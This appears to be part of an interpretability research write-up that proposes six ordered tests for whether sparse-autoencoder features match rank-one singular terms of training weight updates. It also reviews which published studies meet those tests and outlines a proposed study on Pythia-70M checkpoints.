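A matrix can be split into rank-one terms in many ways, so a feature's resemblance to one of those terms is weak evidence that training stored the concept there. A convincing case needs six tests, done in order because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret.

| Test | Requirement | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
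| Feature | The feature responds to one concept on held-out text and recurs across SAE seeds | A direction with several meanings, or an accident of SAE training |
| Location | Researchers choose the matrix and its input or output side before they measure alignment | A match that comes from searching the whole model |
| Alignment | The match beats rotated and whitened baselines, after correction for the number of comparisons | Chance, and the crowding of features around a shared direction |
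| History | The rank-one term is absent before training and present after it | A feature that adapted to weights that were already there |
| Deletion | Removing the term removes the feature's effect and spares other features, while removing random terms of equal size does not | A term that does nothing for the feature, or serves many features |
| Addition | Adding only this term to the earlier weights creates the feature | A concept spread over several terms or matrices |

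### The feature and its location

Two SAE features with similar decoder directions can still fire on different inputs, so a test of whether a feature recurs across seeds should also compare its effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for an image encoder. It pairs each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of an SAE from another seed, removes each in turn, and compares the changes in the encoder's output. It also tries replacing the feature with a sum of up to eight features from the second SAE. If only the sum reproduces the effect, the second SAE has split the feature, and no single direction is a reliable candidate for a singular vector.

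*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that input-side singular vectors describe what a layer reads, not what it writes, so the choice of side matters too. Researchers who choose the side after seeing the cosines get twice as many chances of a match, and may end up making a different claim from the one they set out to test.

Fixing the criteria in advance doesn't help much if researchers can still try variants until one passes. Manvi and Tajreen registered their criteria beforehand, but their code tried several block sizes and alternative versions of some matrices, then kept the best passing trial. All 182 combinations of matrix type and layer passed. One criterion required a rank correlation of only 0.05 between a direction's predicted and actual effects on the vocabulary, and it did not apply to the first six layers.

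### Alignment and history

The alignment test has to repeat the whole search after each random rotation. If it uses a feature's largest cosine with 512 singular vectors, it must also use the largest of 512 after every rotation. Testing more features requires more rotations. With 200 features and an overall error rate of 5%, each feature needs a p-value below 0.00025, which takes at least 4,000 rotations. Testing all 32,768 features of a typical dictionary would take more than 650,000. The cosine should also be large, since in hundreds of dimensions a cosine of 0.2 can be statistically significant even though the singular vector accounts for only 4% of the feature's squared length.

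The history test has a trap. Let σuvᵀ be a singular term of ΔW. Then

uᵀWv = uᵀW₀v + σ,

so the matrix's response along this pair of directions always grows by σ. That doesn't show that the response was absent before. If it grew from 5 to 8, training strengthened something that already existed. Only a value of uᵀW₀v close to zero counts as absence.

Showing that the feature was absent is harder. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted an SAE to the final unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M and found that the SAE failed on early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). If a feature doesn't activate at an early checkpoint, the reason may only be that the SAE doesn't fit that version of the model. One remedy is to train a separate SAE for each checkpoint. Another is to train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding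 Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on three open models of about a billion parameters.

A feature's firing pattern can also appear long before its direction settles. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and followed 51 features that persisted through most of it. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the features' firing patterns already resembled the final ones, but their decoder directions were nearly random relative to the final directions. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs raised the model's loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). Some of this change in direction may come from training a new SAE each time. About a third of the features were weakly active even before training began.

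A direction can appear during training even if the model already had the concept. Training changed how the model writes the feature, rather than adding it, if the same firing pattern was there before.

### Deletion and addition

Before deleting a rank-one term from the weights, researchers should check that removing the SAE feature itself changes the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests this by setting the chosen features to zero, rebuilding the activation, and adding back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the removal can affect the result. Its controls are equally large sets of other features with similar frequency and strength. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. Deleting the right term should change the output in much the same way as removing the feature.

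Random terms of equal size are a weak control, because in 512 dimensions a random reading direction picks up only about 4% of a typical input's length. Researchers should also delete other singular terms that contribute about as much to the layer's output on ordinary text.

If deleting a term has no effect, another part of the model may be doing the same job. In Stecher and colleagues' study, removing features one at a time showed no difference in importance between broad and narrow features. But removing the 51 persistent features together raised the loss by 0.90, while removing 52 narrow features lowered it by 0.01.

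An SAE feature also doesn't specify which rank-one term to delete, because its decoder direction d gives the term's writing direction but not its reading direction. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, raises this problem when discussing whether SAEs could be used to edit weights. One solution is to delete d(Wᵀd)ᵀ, which is everything the matrix writes along d. If d is a left singular vector, this is its singular term. The formula also works for unaligned features, which allows a fair comparison. If deletion is no more selective for aligned features than for unaligned ones, alignment tells us little about how the model stores concepts.

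The same post describes the nearest thing so far to a successful deletion. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, only one number was trained, the strength of a rank-one subcomponent labelled as German. This reduced the model's predictions on German text to chance and left French and Spanish almost untouched, whereas ordinary rank-one adapters damaged both, even when restricted to the same matrix. But the edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of setting its strength to zero, so it was not strictly a deletion. The subcomponent is also not a singular term, and nobody has checked when it appeared in training.

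The addition test is the most demanding. A new term adds only σ(v · x)u to the layer's output, so it can create the feature only if the layer's inputs already distinguish the concept at the earlier checkpoint. Adding a term to the random weights from step 0 would therefore fail even if the hypothesis were true. Researchers should start from a later checkpoint and first add the matrix's whole ΔW. If that doesn't create the feature, adding the individual term would be uninformative. They should also add the term at its original scale, unlike the reinforcement learning studies that scaled the top terms up to match the norm of the whole update.

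### A match that fails deletion

Suppose a matrix starts as W₀ = u₂v₂ᵀ and training adds the term 3u₁v₁ᵀ. The result has singular values 3 and 1. Feature A lies along v₁, and feature B lies halfway between v₁ and v₂, at 45 degrees to each. The table shows what happens when we delete the first term, with outputs written as components along u₁ and u₂:

| Input | Output before deletion | Output after deletion | Loss of length |
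|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | (3, 0), length 3 | (0, 0), length 0 | 100% |
| Feature B | (2.12, 0.71), length 2.24 | (0, 0.71), length 0.71 | 68% |

Feature A matches v₁ perfectly. The term was absent before training, and adding it to W₀ raises the response to A from 0 to 3. But the term responds to anything with a component along v₁, so it is not a correction for A alone. Deleting it also removes most of the response to B.

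The damage shrinks as the angle between the features grows. A feature 60 degrees from v₁ in the same plane would lose 50% of its output length, one at 75 degrees would lose 22%, and one at 85 degrees would lose 3%. Deletion can therefore be selective when the other features are nearly perpendicular to the term's reading direction.

Another rank-one term does pass the deletion test here. Subtracting 3u₁(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ removes the response to A and leaves the response to B unchanged. This term is not one of the matrix's singular terms. Its reading direction is 45 degrees from A, a cosine of only 0.71, but matches A exactly after the whitening correction. Choosing a term by plain cosine alone would therefore give the wrong one.

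Xu's modular arithmetic experiments show a different kind of failure, since blocking the gradient directions that strongly affected the measured features did not slow learning.

### Which tests existing studies have met

As of December 2026, no published study has run the whole sequence. In the table, "partly" means that a study ran a weaker or related version of the test, or met it by design. Steering a model along a direction does not count as deletion.

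| Study | Feature | Location | Alignment | History | Deletion | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues, toy model | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Franco and colleagues, GPT-2 and Pythia | no | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| Merullo and colleagues | no | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Ahmad and colleagues | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Sun and colleagues | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
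| Manvi and Tajreen | no | partly | no | no | no | no |
| *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | no | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| *From Weights to Concepts*, fine-tuning updates | no | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| Ward and colleagues | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Cai and colleagues | no | partly | no | partly | no | partly |
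| Xu, gradient directions | no | no | partly | no | failed | failed |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | partly | no | no | no | partly | no |
| *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* | partly | no | no | no | partly | no |

The toy model comes closest to showing that a feature encodes a rank correction. Its true features are known, so it passes the feature test without an SAE. The deletion and addition tests are still missing but would be easy to run.

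Among language model studies, the one by Ward and colleagues addresses the most tests, but largely because its design fixes the location and history of each rank-one term in advance. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains why rank one is appealing. A higher-rank adapter BA gives the same update as (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M, so the update does not determine the adapter's individual units. In a rank-one adapter, the update determines the reading and writing directions up to scale and sign.

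According to the same work, one team linked a rotation of the writing direction during training to the onset of harmful behaviour, but another found the same rotation when training on harmless data. The history test therefore needs a control model trained on text without the concept.

The singular values of an update cannot replace the causal tests either. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) computed these values for a medically specialised model and used them only to choose which parts of the update to test.

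### A study on Pythia

Pythia-70M would be a good place to run all six tests. The Pythia models have 154 public checkpoints, and Enkhbayar used a public SAE with 32,768 features for the residual stream after this model's fourth layer. The study could look like this:

| Part | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 |
| SAEs | Three new seeds per checkpoint, plus the public SAE for the final model |
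| Text | 10 million tokens, half for choosing features and matrices and half for testing |
| Matrices | The attention output matrix and second MLP matrix in each of the first four layers |
| Comparison | Decoder directions against left singular vectors of ΔW |
| Features | 200 chosen at random from those that pass the feature test and first appear after step 10,000 |
| Baselines | 10,000 rotations within the span of the singular vectors, with and without whitening |

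Apart from the embedding and constant biases, only these eight matrices write to the residual stream up to that point, so researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to the match with a feature's encoder direction. They would keep a feature only if one matrix contributes at least half of the match, and test the feature against that matrix alone. They would compute ΔW over the interval between checkpoints in which the feature first appears.

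With 10 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 gives about 1,000 examples. Stecher and colleagues used 20,000 tokens and counted only features active on at least 0.5% of them, which excludes most specific concepts. If 20% of the 200 sampled features pass every test, the true share is probably between 15% and 26%, and if none pass, it is probably below 1.5%.

A reasonable threshold for alignment would be an absolute cosine of at least 0.7, which means about half of the feature's squared length lies along the singular vector. For deletion, the feature's average activity should fall by at least 80%, while the average activity of control features with similar frequency and strength should fall by less than 5%. For addition, the edited matrix's output along u should distinguish tokens with the concept nearly as well as it does when researchers add the whole ΔW. These thresholds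 are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance matters more than their exact values.

Three alternative bases should go through the same tests with the same number of terms: principal components of the matrix's output, rotated singular vectors, and parameter subcomponents fitted to ΔW. For a principal component p, the term to delete is p(ΔWᵀp)ᵀ. The subcomponents would take the most compute to obtain, because each interval needs a new decomposition.

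Researchers should first check whether rounding has erased the weight changes. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, low-precision storage rounded away the changes to 77–98% of the weights. If many entries of ΔW are exactly zero, researchers should use a longer interval. They should also run the whole procedure on Franco and colleagues' toy model, where aligned features are known to exist. If the procedure finds none there, failing to find them in Pythia would not be evidence that they are absent.

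The amount of computing required looks manageable. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trained SAEs across checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran most of its experiments on a single GPU. It saved time by starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE. The proposed study should not do this, because inherited directions would make features look more continuous across checkpoints than they are.

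A version of the experiment that uses fine-tuning would take less compute. The addition test would also be more likely to work, because the original model already has most of the abilities that a new concept depends on. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses SAEs to study fine-tuned models, and similar SAEs could supply the features. But a positive result would apply only to fine-tuning, not to the concepts a model learns in its original training.

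Different results would count against different parts of the hypothesis:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Real singular vectors match features no better than rotated ones | The alignment claim fails for these matrices |
| Principal components match features equally well | High variance could explain the alignment |
| Features align, but deletion also damages many others | The singular terms are not corrections for single concepts |
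| Parameter subcomponents pass deletion and addition, but singular terms fail | Concepts may be rank corrections, but the SVD does not find them |
| The whole ΔW creates the feature, but no single term does | The concept is spread over several terms |
| Even the whole ΔW does not create the feature | The feature depends on changes elsewhere, and the addition test is inconclusive |
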